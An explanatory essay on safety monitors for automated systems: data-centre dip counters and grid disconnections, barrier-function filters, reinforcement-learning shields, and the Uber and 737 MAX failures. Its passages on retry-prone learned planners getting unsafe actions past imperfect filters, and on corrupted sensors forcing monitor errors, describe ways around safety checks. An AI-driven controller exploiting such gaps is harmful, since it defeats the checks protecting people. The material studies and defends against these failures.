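On 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrester caused a lasting short circuit on a power line in the eastern United States. Grid equipment commonly switches a line back on after a fault, because many faults clear by themselves. This line was set to try three times from each end. The two ends made some of their attempts at different moments, so the fault caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42–66 milliseconds, for a total of about a third of a second.

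NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains why nearby data centres responded so strongly. They use batteries or flywheels to bridge brief voltage dips, and many also count the dips. A typical counter transfers the data centre to backup power after three dips in one minute and keeps it there until someone reconnects it by hand. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this approach "3 strikes you're out". In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres.

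No one-minute period contained more than four of the dips, so a limit of five would have kept these counters from acting. NERC also advised grid operators to consider such counters when timing repeated attempts to switch a line back on. Nobody had coordinated the settings of the grid's equipment with those of the data centres' counters, though neither had malfunctioned.

The grid remained stable. With less demand, the frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and the voltage to 7% above normal, and operators switched off equipment that supports the voltage. The manual reset prolonged a brief disturbance, but if an automatic reset had brought every data centre back after the same delay, the grid would have had to supply 1,260 MW at once. NERC therefore recommended agreeing on how fast large users may reconnect.

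### One counter, thousands of copies

Moving to backup power after three dips makes sense for a single data centre. Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary by an Amazon data-centre engineer, points out that switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing power to its computers is very expensive. The harm to the grid depends on how many other data centres switch at the same time.

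Suppose 420 backup systems each supply 3 MW, for a total of 1,260 MW, and each has a 1% chance of leaving the grid in a given hour. If they act independently, about four leave in an average hour, removing about 13 MW, and a loss of more than 60 MW almost never happens. If they all have the same counter and register the same dips, they leave together. The average loss is still 13 MW per hour, but each hour now carries a 1% chance of losing all 1,260 MW at once. Testing one system wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because its own chance of leaving is the same in both.

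Monitors with the same settings can all act at once even when nothing has failed, like identical fire detectors pointed at the same welder. Different settings can spread out the losses, but only if each loss is small enough and they are far enough apart. In South Australia, the wind farms with a limit of two voltage dips dropped out about six seconds before those with a limit of five, and the state still lost power. At a few turbines, only two dips were deep enough to count, and these turbines kept running.

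The losses have grown since 2024. On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia switched nearly 3.9 gigawatts of demand to their own generators after a routine disturbance, the largest such transfer in the history of PJM, the grid operator (PJM, 2026). The Amazon engineer treats it as a repeat of the 2024 failure, but the published details don't establish that dip counters caused it. Many backup systems responding to a single dip could have had the same effect.

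The regulator NERC had already issued an alert on 4 May that set out seven actions for grid companies, according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). An earlier round of responses had shown that the companies generally lacked adequate procedures for loads from computing facilities, according to NERC's *Level 3 Alert* (2026). One action is to obtain these facilities' protection settings and study how the facilities respond to faults, as Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) explains. This addresses the lack of information that had left AEMO unaware of the wind farms' counters.

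Sources disagree on whether the alert is binding. NERC wrote that companies must implement the actions, while Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* calls them voluntary guidelines. Regulators are also introducing binding rules. According to the Power Magazine commentary, new requirements for staying connected during dips took effect in Texas on 1 August 2026, and the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to submit standards for computing loads by 31 December. PJM sent the regulator its own proposal on 16 November.

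The commentary recommends abandoning counters that keep a data centre off the grid for hours. It also recommends that grid companies publish how their lines switch back on, so that data centres can choose compatible settings. The engineer works for a company that would have to follow the new rules, and he argues that the industry should help write them, but his account of the 2024 event matches NERC's.

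### How far the evidence carries over

The defibrillator trials provide the strongest evidence in either field because they assigned settings to patients at random and measured the harm. Longer waiting worked there because many fast rhythms end by themselves, a needless shock can do serious harm, and most patients can tolerate a few more seconds. Many other systems don't share these conditions. For example, an obstacle in front of the robot vehicle will probably still be there a second later, and by then the vehicle may be unable to stop. Designers of other monitors can copy the trials' method more safely than their settings, by recording how often an alarm clears without intervention and how much harm occurs while the monitor waits.

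A designer can collect some of this evidence without delaying any overrides. The PainFREE researchers noticed that rhythms ended while the defibrillator was charging, a delay the device already had. A robot's monitor could likewise record its sensor readings between the decision to brake and when the brakes engage. If a third of the hazards disappear in that time, many of the alarms are probably brief errors.

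Grid investigators traced particular losses to particular settings, but their reports can't show whether the counters did more harm than good overall, because they cover large disconnections and not the times a counter saved a turbine from damage. The events do show that tests on one device can miss a serious danger to the whole system. The same could happen wherever many machines run identical monitors and receive the same signal. For example, if a thousand delivery robots are set to stop after three lost satellite fixes, one burst of radio interference could leave them blocking pavements across a city, even if stopping is the safest choice for each robot.

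## Safety filters around learned controllers, 2014 to 2026

A safety filter for a moving machine can change each command only as much as safety requires, whereas a defibrillator or a data centre's backup system either intervenes or does not. This suits learned controllers, because most of their commands are sensible. Many such filters use control barrier functions, which Aaron Ames and colleagues introduced in their present form in 2014. The basic method assumes that the filter knows the machine's true state, so much of the later research deals with sensor readings that are wrong, late or incomplete.

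### Finding the nearest safe command

A control barrier function h gives each state a number, which is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it isn't. The filter keeps h from going negative by limiting how fast it can fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h.

Here α is a positive constant, although the general theory allows other functions. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero too, so h never crosses. Among all the commands u that obey this limit, the filter picks the one closest to the primary controller's proposal:

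minimise (u − proposed command)², subject to the limit on h.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) presents the safety filter in its standard form, a quadratic program, which a computer can usually solve within each control cycle.

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall at speed v and must stay at least 1 m away. If d is its distance from the wall, then h = d − 1, and h falls by v every second. With α = 1 per second, the limit becomes

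v ≤ d − 1.

At 3 m, the vehicle may drive at up to 2 m/s. The filter passes a 1.5 m/s command from the primary controller unchanged and reduces a 3 m/s command to 2 m/s. A vehicle that always drives at the limit covers 63% of the distance left to the 1 m mark every second, so it slows down smoothly and never comes closer than 1 m. The correction starts small and grows, which avoids the abrupt switching that Simplex needs hysteresis to prevent.

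This simple version assumes that the vehicle can change speed instantly. To follow the limit down from 2 m/s, it would have to brake at 2 m/s², twice the robot vehicle's maximum. Setting α to 0.5 fixes this, but the vehicle must then start slowing 5 m from the wall, although full braking from 3 m would be enough. Filters based on a backup manoeuvre are less cautious because they check whether the vehicle could still stop by braking fully.

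### One false distance reading

Suppose the vehicle is 3 m from the wall and its sensor gives a reading every 40 milliseconds. A single false reading of 1.2 m cuts the speed limit from 2 m/s to 0.2 m/s, so the vehicle covers 8 mm in that interval instead of 80 mm. Because the filter has no latch or dwell time, the next correct reading restores the old limit.

A false reading of 10 m raises the limit to 9 m/s. If the primary controller commands that speed, the vehicle travels 0.36 m before the next reading, leaving it a safe 2.64 m from the wall. A correct reading then lowers the limit to 1.64 m/s. Six false readings in a row, lasting about a quarter of a second, would bring the vehicle to 0.84 m from the wall and break the rule.

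A real vehicle's inertia filters out much of a brief error, because the vehicle can't accelerate to 9 m/s in 40 milliseconds. It also can't slow from 9 m/s to 1.64 m/s in that time, so an error that lasts long enough for it to gain speed may leave it unable to stop.

A designer can treat the two kinds of error differently by lowering the limit at once but raising it only after several readings agree. Like a delay before returning control in Simplex, this gives up some speed but none of the safety margin. The filter can also reject impossible changes, such as a 7 m increase in the distance to a fixed wall between two readings.

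### Allowing for sensor error

If the sensor's error has a known maximum, the filter can restore the guarantee by assuming the worst case. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced this idea for systems that estimate their state from sensor data such as camera images. The filter must find one command that is safe for every state the system could be in, given its estimate.

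Suppose the distance reading can be wrong by up to 0.3 m. The limit becomes

v ≤ measured distance − 0.3 − 1.

When the sensor reads 3 m, the filter now limits the vehicle to 1.7 m/s instead of 2 m/s. If the true distance is 2.7 m, this is the right limit. If it is 3.3 m, the vehicle could have driven safely at 2.3 m/s, so the limit is 0.6 m/s lower than necessary. The vehicle stops when the sensor reads 1.3 m, which puts it between 1 and 1.6 m from the wall.

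With larger estimation errors, there may be no command that satisfies the filter. Suppose a small robot has to stay at least 1 m from both walls of a corridor 2.4 m wide, and it estimates that it is in the middle, give or take 0.3 m. It could already be 0.1 m too close to either wall, so the filter requires it to move left and right at once. If the error were at most 0.2 m, standing still would satisfy both conditions.

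In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined this approach with backup manoeuvres. They tested it in simulation and on a Segway that used a stereo camera to estimate its state, and reported that it was more robust than a standard barrier function. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a different condition for the same problem and claims stronger guarantees for the type of error it considers. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also accounts for the limits of the motors and brakes. It predicts the backup manoeuvre from the estimated state and requires h to stay above an error margin throughout, which keeps the true system safe if the margin is large enough.

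None of these guarantees covers an error larger than the assumed maximum. With an allowance of 0.3 m, the false reading of 10 m still permits 8.7 m/s. An allowance of 7 m would cover this error, but the vehicle would stop whenever the sensor read less than 8 m. Error bounds work well for fairly small errors that are always present, but rare large spikes need a separate check that removes them first.

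### Intervening late in the F-16

A barrier filter starts correcting early and gently, whereas the F-16's ground-collision system waits until almost the last moment and then takes full control. It waits because avoiding interference is a higher priority in its design than preventing collisions. A barrier filter would repeatedly resist a pilot who was flying low on purpose, as fighter pilots often do.

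Late activation leaves little time to confirm a hazard. In the dive that Hobbs and colleagues describe, the aircraft lost over 900 feet per second on average, so waiting one more second would have used roughly a third of its remaining height at recovery. At that rate, an aircraft loses about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds, the nuisance limit from the 1995 pilot tests. The system can decide quickly partly because it compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of terrain, which doesn't move.

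The US Air Force has credited the system with saving more than ten pilots since 2014. This is good evidence that it acts on real hazards in time, but a count of rescues doesn't show how often the system pulled up needlessly or failed to act.

ASTM F3269, a standard practice from ASTM International, describes the same general arrangement for aircraft. The 2017 edition dealt with unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft systems more generally. The standard calls the primary controller a "complex function" and adds a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions, and an input manager that checks incoming data before the monitor uses them. The standard covers the architecture, so designers still have to choose thresholds and confirmation times for each aircraft.

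### Shields for controllers that learn

In reinforcement learning, a controller tries actions and gradually learns which ones lead to the highest numerical reward. On a real machine, some of those trials could be disastrous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the shield game of Bloem and colleagues to protect the machine during and after training.

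One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The controller opens and closes an inlet valve to use as little energy as possible, but it starts without a model of how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open.

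From these rules and flow rates, the software computes a shield that prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres and bring the level to 99. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed could remove 3 litres. Between these levels, the controller is free to learn which settings save energy. The game used to compute this shield has 602 states.

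Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield acts before the controller chooses and gives it a list of safe actions. A post-posed shield acts after the controller chooses and replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. A post-posed shield also works with an already trained controller, which needs no information about the shield. If the controller ranks several actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

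If a post-posed shield replaces an action during training, the designer must decide what the controller should learn from it. Penalising the unsafe action teaches the controller to avoid it, but doesn't guarantee that it always will. Crediting the unsafe action with the safe replacement's reward may teach the controller to keep proposing unsafe actions, as happened with the inverted pendulum in Phan and colleagues' experiment. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

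*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compared agents trained with a shield to agents that received one only after training. It reports that the agents trained with a shield performed better in simulated systems that included a bouncing ball, a cruise control and an oil pump. This is probably because an agent trained without a shield learns to rely on actions that the shield later blocks.

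The guarantee holds only if the simplified model of the environment includes everything the environment might do. Suppose a pipe bursts and the tank loses 5 litres per second, which the model excludes. The game used to build the shield counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work where the model is correct. The shield then permits every action from that point on, so it stops protecting the tank just when something unfamiliar happens. An engineer could use the same event to trigger an alarm and a fallback.

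A shield also enforces only the rules it is given. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted zone. Three monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults in 108 runs each. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission detected 59% of them and raised the success rate from 44% to 73%.

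### When no action is certainly safe

Forbidding every action that could end badly may leave a controller with no actions to take. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) therefore used shields that estimate the probability of harm. The shields looked 10 steps ahead in tests on a simulated warehouse and the arcade game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze.

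Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. If a shield accepts a 1% chance of disaster at every step, a controller that always takes the full 1% risk has a 63% chance of disaster within 100 steps. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out that standard probabilistic shields don't keep the overall risk below a stated limit, and presents shields that use the controller's history to keep it below that limit.

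It also proves that no shield can guarantee such a limit and still allow every controller that would have respected it. For example, suppose the limit is 1% and a coin toss sends a robot down one of two routes, each with a shortcut that carries a 2% risk of a crash. A robot that takes the shortcut on only one route has a total risk of 1%, whichever route that is. A shield that allows both of these robots must allow both shortcuts, but then a robot that takes whichever shortcut it meets has a risk of 2%. To guarantee the limit, the shield must block at least one shortcut, even for a robot that would have stayed within the limit.

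### Late information

Sensors and networks take time to deliver data, so a shield may be acting on outdated observations. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents shields that stay safe for delays up to a known maximum. The shield stores the commands it has sent since the last observation and computes every state they could have led to. It then permits only actions that are safe in all of those states.

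The shields were tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a driving program modified to be more reckless. In one scenario, pedestrians could move up to 1 m in any direction in each half-second step. With a delay of three steps, a pedestrian might be 3 m from their last observed position, and a car driving at 10 m/s covers 15 m in that time. The shield therefore braked earlier as the delay grew. Computing the shield took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay.

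In a second scenario, two cars approached a crossing with no signals, and the shield prevented a collision in every test. With longer delays, it switched on and off several times in one run, because it guarded against the other car's worst-case behavior and that car usually did something harmless. In the pedestrian tests, rounding errors in the model sometimes left the shield with no action it could prove safe. No safety rule was broken, but the proof didn't cover those moments.

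Confirmation time is also a delay, so designers could use this method to account for debouncing in a shield. If a filter in front of the shield accepts a change only at the third matching reading, the change reaches the shield two steps late, and the software can compute a shield for that delay. However, the method requires a maximum delay, and a counter that restarts after every dropout does not have one.

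The number of wrong readings a vehicle can tolerate depends on how close it is to danger. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) sorts a vehicle's states into levels of risk. At the level it calls "safer", the vehicle can misjudge the risk for two cycles in a row before it breaks its distance rule. At "safe" it can do so for one cycle, and at "unsafe" for none. A monitor could use such levels to set its confirmation time, waiting longer when the vehicle is farther from danger.

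### States the sensors cannot see

Even up-to-date readings may leave it uncertain which state a machine is in. Researchers represent this uncertainty as a belief, a list of possible states with a probability for each. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) starts with a shield designed for perfect perception and scores each action by adding up the probabilities of the states in which that shield would allow it. Suppose a robot's belief is 90% that the path is clear, 8% that a person is on it, and 2% that a box is. If driving on is acceptable unless a person is there, the action scores 92%, and a shield that requires 95% would block it.

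Those probabilities may be wrong if they come from a neural network. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which sets error margins from a sample of past errors and doesn't need a precise model of the sensor. For example, if 95% of past position errors were below 0.4 m, the shield treats every position within about 0.4 m of the estimate as possible. In a case study, this made agents less likely to reach unsafe states than a shield that assumed perfect perception. The guarantee is local, meaning that each permitted action very probably leaves a safe way to continue.

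*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes shields that need only a partial model of the environment. A shield can fail if the model is wrong about which state transitions are possible. It can also guarantee that an agent eventually reaches its goal, but not by any set time, so that guarantee wouldn't help a machine with a deadline.

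*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) accounts for uncertainty about the model's probabilities with a monitor that learns a range for each one and calculates the risk from the worst values in those ranges. If the chance that a ground vehicle drives onto a runway is between 10% and 30%, the monitor uses the value that makes a collision most likely. Its risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same sensor data, provided that the true probabilities lie within the ranges. In the paper's tests, it was safer and more accurate than monitors trained on the same amount of data without a model.

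A monitor's alarm can be justified even if nothing bad would have happened. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) therefore judges alarms by the risk the observations implied. It counts an alarm as missed when a sequence of observations implies a risk above a set threshold but doesn't trigger the monitor. This is a fair test of how well the monitor detects risk, but operators also need to count the alarms raised when there was no real hazard.

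### Bounds from measured error rates

If a monitor makes errors at stable rates, engineers can include those rates in the safety calculation. S. Kaczmarek's method, described in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), does this by using the monitor's measured rates of missed hazards and false alarms, and the measured spread of its reaction times, to limit the probability of failure over a set period.

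Suppose a hazard arises once every 100 hours, and the monitor misses 1% of hazards and reacts too late to another 2%. If the fallback always works when it starts in time, the system fails about once every 3,300 hours. Halving the number of late reactions would prevent as many failures as eliminating all the misses.

Measured rates may not hold in use. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tuned one robot-arm monitor to give 5% false alarms on validation data, but it gave 26.5% in their evaluation. They also found that a common score for detecting failures was misleading. Every failed run in their data had reached the 220-step limit, so a simple detector that counted steps since the last progress scored 0.979, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Correcting for run length lowered its score to 0.637.

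*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) includes such changes in its limit on missed hazards:

chance of a missed hazard ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + shift.

Here δ is the error rate the designer chose, n is the number of calibration examples, and the shift measures how much conditions in use differ from those during calibration. With δ = 5%, 99 examples and no shift, the limit is 6%. A shift of 10% raises the limit to 16%. More calibration data reduces only the middle term, and designers rarely know the shift in advance.

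False alarms can also add up if a monitor checks repeatedly. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) limits the chance of any false alarm across all of the monitor's readings, as Cao and colleagues' betting method does. A 1% limit on each check would allow far more false alarms over a long run.

### A controller that keeps asking

A similar problem arises when a controller can submit several proposals. Suppose a filter tests each one and wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe actions. Learned planners often try again after a rejection. If a planner submits ten unsafe actions and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

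1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If a filter has a 5% chance of missing each unsafe action and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 50 is 92%. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that this can happen even if the planner isn't malicious. The chance depends on how the errors are related. For ten unsafe actions, it is 5% if the filter always misses either all of them or none, and 50% if it never misses more than one.

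One solution is for the filter to decide which actions are safe before it considers any proposal, and to limit the chance that this set contains even one unsafe action. The planner can then propose any number of actions without raising the risk that the filter accepts an unsafe one. A preemptive shield's list of safe actions works this way. A barrier filter also defines a set of permitted commands, but it needs an accurate state estimate and an accurate model.

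Wan and colleagues prove that a limit on executing unsafe proposals holds for every possible controller if and only if the filter controls the risk for the whole set. Over a run of T steps, the chance of breaking a safety rule is then at most

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T + η,

where ε is the risk that the set is wrong at each step and η is the remaining risk in the design, including the fallback. Engineers can replace the controller during the run without changing this limit.

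At ten decisions a second, one hour has 36,000 steps. To keep the summed risk over that hour below 1 in 1,000, the average risk per step must be below about 3 in 100 million, which is extremely hard to demonstrate by testing. Wan and colleagues therefore also allow a single risk for the whole run. The filter maintains a region that contains the true state throughout the run with a stated probability, and calculates the permitted actions from that region.

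They also show that no filter can make up for missing information. Suppose the sensors give nearly the same data in two situations that require different decisions. Let a be the chance of permitting an unsafe action, b the chance of needlessly blocking a useful one, and δ a measure of how different the sensor data are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. Then

a + b + δ ≥ 1.

For example, thick fog may make an empty road and a road with a pedestrian look identical to a car's camera, so δ = 0. If the filter lets the car drive on in 90% of cases when the road is empty, it also does so in at least 90% of cases when a pedestrian is there. A better algorithm can't change this, but a radar that raised δ to 0.8 could lower the minimum to 10%.

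### When some measurements can be completely wrong

Error rates and error bounds don't help if a sensor can report anything at all, because of a severe fault or because someone has tampered with it. Al-Eryani worked out when runtime assurance can still keep its guarantee if up to q measurement channels are corrupted in this way. The condition is that

after removing any 2q channels, the remaining ones still determine the system's state.

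Control engineers call a system 2q-sparse observable if its state can still be determined after removing any 2q sensors, where q is the number that may be wrong. Two-of-three voting is a simple case. One of three identical sensors may be wrong, so q = 1, and after removing any two, the third still gives the measurement. With only two sensors, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. The sensors don't all have to measure the same quantity. A speed sensor can be redundant if the system can calculate speed from successive positions.

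The condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor that reacts instantly, has noise-free measurements, and overrides only when the state has left a set region. If the measurements are noisy, the condition is still necessary, but the guarantee also depends on how often the monitor rejects correct data.

If the condition fails, a safe state and an unsafe one can produce the same measurements, and more readings won't distinguish them. A monitor can still prioritize safety over availability by overriding whenever any state that fits the measurements is outside the permitted region. Without noise, this rule never misses a hazard, but it can cause needless overrides, and whoever controls the corrupted channels may be able to force them.

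Often the monitor only has to detect whether the system is near a safety limit, which takes less information than determining the full state. In a simulated mobile-phone network with six cells and eight measurement channels, the guarantee could hold despite one corrupted channel if the monitor needed the load on every cell, two if the safety limit concerned a single cell, and three if it concerned only the total load.

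Adding measurements that outsiders cannot influence helps even more. With three of these trusted channels, the network could tolerate corruption of all six others. With two, it could tolerate two corrupted channels if the trusted ones were at neighbouring cells, but only one if they were far apart. Al-Eryani warns against treating this as a general rule, because a different network could give the opposite result.

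These numbers come from a simplified linear model of one small network, with the same channels assumed to stay corrupted throughout. An error of about 0.14% in the model raised the calculated number of tolerable corrupted channels from one to three, although the network itself was no more robust. Engineers who rely on this condition therefore need to report the margin by which it holds, as well as whether it holds.

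## Suppressed braking and repeated trim: Uber and the Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 onward

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its designers feared false alarms, so they had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, and that wait took up most of the last 1.2 seconds before impact. Within the next twelve months, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after flight software acted on a false sensor reading and pushed the nose down. The software had no way to recognise a false alarm and could repeat its override without limit.

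### 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. On the evening of 18 March it was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an employee behind the wheel to supervise. It hit a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found no sensor failure. The radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

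To predict where an object would go, the software classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then combined the usual goal of that class, such as following the lane, with the object's earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded those positions and treated the object as new.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
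| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

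When the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so after most changes the software assumed that she was standing still, although she was walking steadily across the road. A change of class had much the same effect as the one negative reading that clears a k-in-a-row counter.

Keeping the history might not have been enough. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had more than one sighting classified the same way, and it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it could have predicted her crossing only from her observed movement, because it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had not designed the software to account for jaywalkers, although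 its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and its operators, who were trained for such encounters, told investigators that they met jaywalkers.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and the car had no room to steer past her. The software detected an emergency only at that point, when nearly four-fifths of the time between first detection and impact had passed.

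### The second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as needing to brake harder than 7 m/s², or to increase braking faster than 5 m/s³, to avoid a collision. It responded with "action suppression", holding back the braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently when it didn't need to. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

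The stopping-distance formula shows what that second was worth. At 1.2 seconds the car was moving at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and the recorded speeds put it about 22 m from the point of impact. To stop, it needed

19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 m at the software's limit of 7 m/s²;

19.3² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21 m at the 0.92 g that police measured for this car on this road.

Full braking could therefore have stopped the car with about a metre to spare, but only if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Real brakes take a few tenths of a second, so braking alone probably could no longer have prevented a collision, unless slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would still have prevented a severe collision by cutting the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17. But at the build-up limit of 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², so a car that obeyed both limits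 would have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph.

When the one-second suppression ended, about 3.5 m remained before impact, and even full braking could have slowed the car by only another 4 mph. The software did not brake hard because another rule allowed that only if it would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently. Removing only the one-second wait would therefore have done little more than sound the alarm a second sooner. The NTSB accepted that a short suppression could be reasonable in a system still under development, where false alarms are expected, but objected to combining it with a rule against braking hard just to make a crash less severe.

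### The operator and the disabled brakes

During that second, the operator was the fallback. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, from six seconds before the impact until one second before it. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond.

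The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

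Calling the operator's inattention the probable cause and Uber's safety practices a contributing factor can hide how closely the two were connected. Uber had designed a delay that relied on the operator's attention, and people are consistently bad at watching for rare failures. About five months before the crash, it had also cut the crew from two operators to one. It recorded its operators on camera but seldom checked the recordings. In the three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times.

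The Volvo also had a factory system that warned of collisions and braked automatically, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The factory system braked about 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. In 17 cases this slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

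Volvo ran this simulation of its own product and assumed perfect sensors. The factory system was also designed to respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, about the speed the car was travelling. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. These results make it likely that the factory system would at least have reduced the harm.

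### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. The new software keeps an object's tracking history when it reclassifies the object, and can predict that a pedestrian will cross outside a crosswalk. Uber shortened the braking suppression period in stages while checking for false alarms, and then removed it. The car now brakes hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Uber also quadrupled the limit on how quickly deceleration can increase, to 20 m/s³, so the car can reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4.

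Uber moved its own radars to another frequency so that Volvo's braking system could stay on, and agreed with Volvo on when each system takes priority. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time.

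That result suggests that better tracking, which saved more than three seconds, mattered more than removing the one-second wait. Uber also reported no increase in false hard braking, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, which is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph on busier roads.

### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall and in tight turns, they make the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down and make the column heavier to pull. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. According to FAA (2020),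 the US aviation regulator's review of the aircraft, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27° per second, by at most 2.5° per activation.

The original version of MCAS read one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight. The pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, which also move the stabiliser. But releasing a trim switch reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again and could move the stabiliser by the full permitted amount.

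The reset therefore removed the limit on MCAS's authority, the total amount by which it could move the stabiliser. A crew that never touched the switches would have faced one movement of up to 2.5°. But if a pilot cancelled 1.5° of each 2.5° movement and then released the switches, the stabiliser would end each cycle 1° farther nose-down. After five cycles it would be 5° out of position, twice the supposed maximum. MCAS measured each movement from the stabiliser's current position, so the total could keep growing. After enough cycles, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up by pulling on the column.

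According to the Indonesian findings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Boeing never considered repeated activation in its simulator tests and assumed that crews would respond correctly to a malfunction within three seconds.

### Seventeen activations in four minutes

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read 21° too high because it had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair, and the installation test did not reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS activated repeatedly. The crew used two cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, which also disabled MCAS, and landed safely.

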